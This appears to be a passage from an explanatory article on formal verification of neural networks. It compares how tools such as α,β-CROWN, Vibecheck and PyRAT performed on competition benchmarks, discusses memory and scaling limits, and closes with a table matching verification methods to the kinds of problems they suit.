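The power-grid benchmark, ML4ACOPF, is based on a problem grid operators solve repeatedly, which is how much each generator should produce to meet demand within physical limits. A ReLU network predicts the solution, and a second part attached to it computes how badly the prediction violates the limits, using sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. The property to verify is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance for every demand in a box.

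α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems. Linear bounds without splitting proved 17, and Agate's intervals proved none. Vibecheck solved 66, so neuron-based searches now handle curved functions nearly as well as ReLUs on networks of this size, which have at most 680,000 parameters.

Transformers are harder to verify, partly because they multiply neurons by each other. On 200 robustness problems for two small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT returned unsat on all 200, taking between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds each, whether or not α,β-CROWN could solve the problem in 100 seconds. This uniform speed is another reason to doubt ACT's verdicts, since one would expect hard problems to take longer. If the organisers removed those verdicts, α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark would rise from 61.5 to 100 and Vibecheck's from 55.5 to 90.2.

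No tool proved any property of the binarised traffic-sign networks, whose activation function jumps between −1 and 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, so at most nine of the properties are true. These networks have at least 2,700 inputs, too many for box splitting even if the activation were continuous, and activation splitting would have to fix a very large number of neurons.

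### What the ranking hides

Bright and SobolBox have results on 11 of the 24 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on all of them, so a low total can reflect missing features as much as weak bounds. The teams also tuned their settings for each benchmark, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Vibecheck came close to α,β-CROWN on most of those seven, so the choice of benchmarks probably didn't decide first place, but it may have hurt tools with less support for large networks.

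A ranking doesn't show whether two tools solve the same problems. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. On 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, three GPU tools solved 2,308 between them, but only 948 were solved by all three. Differences were larger for curved activations. On 600 questions about tanh networks for digits, the CPU tool VeriNet solved 556, while α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB together solved 319. On tanh networks for CIFAR-10, VeriNet solved none and the GPU tools solved 497, nearly all by finding counterexamples.

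König's study tested tools from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, and α,β-CROWN has since gained GenBaB for such activations. The study's results still seem a good reason to run several tools when verifying a network, since default settings can fail badly on a kind of network that the developers did not tune for.

### How large a network can be

The largest network in the regular track is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, taking under 30 seconds each for 15 of them and about 18 minutes each for the other three. PyRAT proved 15.

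Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN left 77 problems unsolved on the vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGG-16. These transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They have two or three layers, while ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

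Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks, because linear bound propagation stores much more than the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights fill about 4 gigabytes, but computing the bounds for 2,048 input boxes at once took 26.8 gigabytes, more memory than the competition's GPU has. Splitting the weights and the bounding matrices between two GPUs reduced this to 13.5 gigabytes on each.

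The bottleneck in branch and bound is instead the optimised slopes, which it keeps for every unstable neuron in every case it is working on. For a digit classifier with six layers, the weights take 1.5 megabytes, and the slopes for 4,096 cases take about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between GPUs saved no memory there, and the extra communication added 4 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes should be divided next. They tested only two GPUs, and their transformer had about 75,000 parameters, so they have not yet tested networks of the size used in deployment.

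OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the transformers in the benchmark. More memory would not be enough to verify a model of this size, since the number of cases in a search can double with every unstable neuron. There is also no obvious box that contains all the texts a property should cover.

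In safeNLP, the tools verify only a small classifier that takes a language model's sentence encodings as input, so a proof does not cover the language model itself. Similarly, the object-detection benchmark uses a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of its main part.

Verifiers can already handle networks large enough to be useful for some control and monitoring tasks. ACAS Xu networks have 13,000 parameters. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of networks with up to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and seven tools settled all 62 of its problems.

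### Matching methods to problems

The guarantees below assume that rounding errors are under control.

| Method | Problems it suits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Finding counterexamples in networks of almost any size | One run of the network checks a counterexample; finding none proves nothing |
| Interval bounds, one pass | Networks trained for interval bounds | A proof or "unknown" |
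| Interval bounds with box splitting | Small, shallow networks with about five inputs or fewer | Correct verdicts; decides every property with a positive margin, given enough time |
| Linear bounds with box splitting | Control networks with few inputs, including curved activations | The same, with far fewer boxes |
| Linear bounds with activation splitting | ReLU networks with many inputs and small boxes | Correct verdicts; can decide every case for ReLU, but only positive margins for curved activations |
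| Exact polynomial solvers | Polynomial constraints with a handful of variables | Decides every case, including touching ones |
| Random sampling | Any network that one can run | A limit on the violating share of the box, with stated confidence |
| Randomized smoothing | Classifiers too large for a verifier | A certified ball for the smoothed classifier, with stated confidence |
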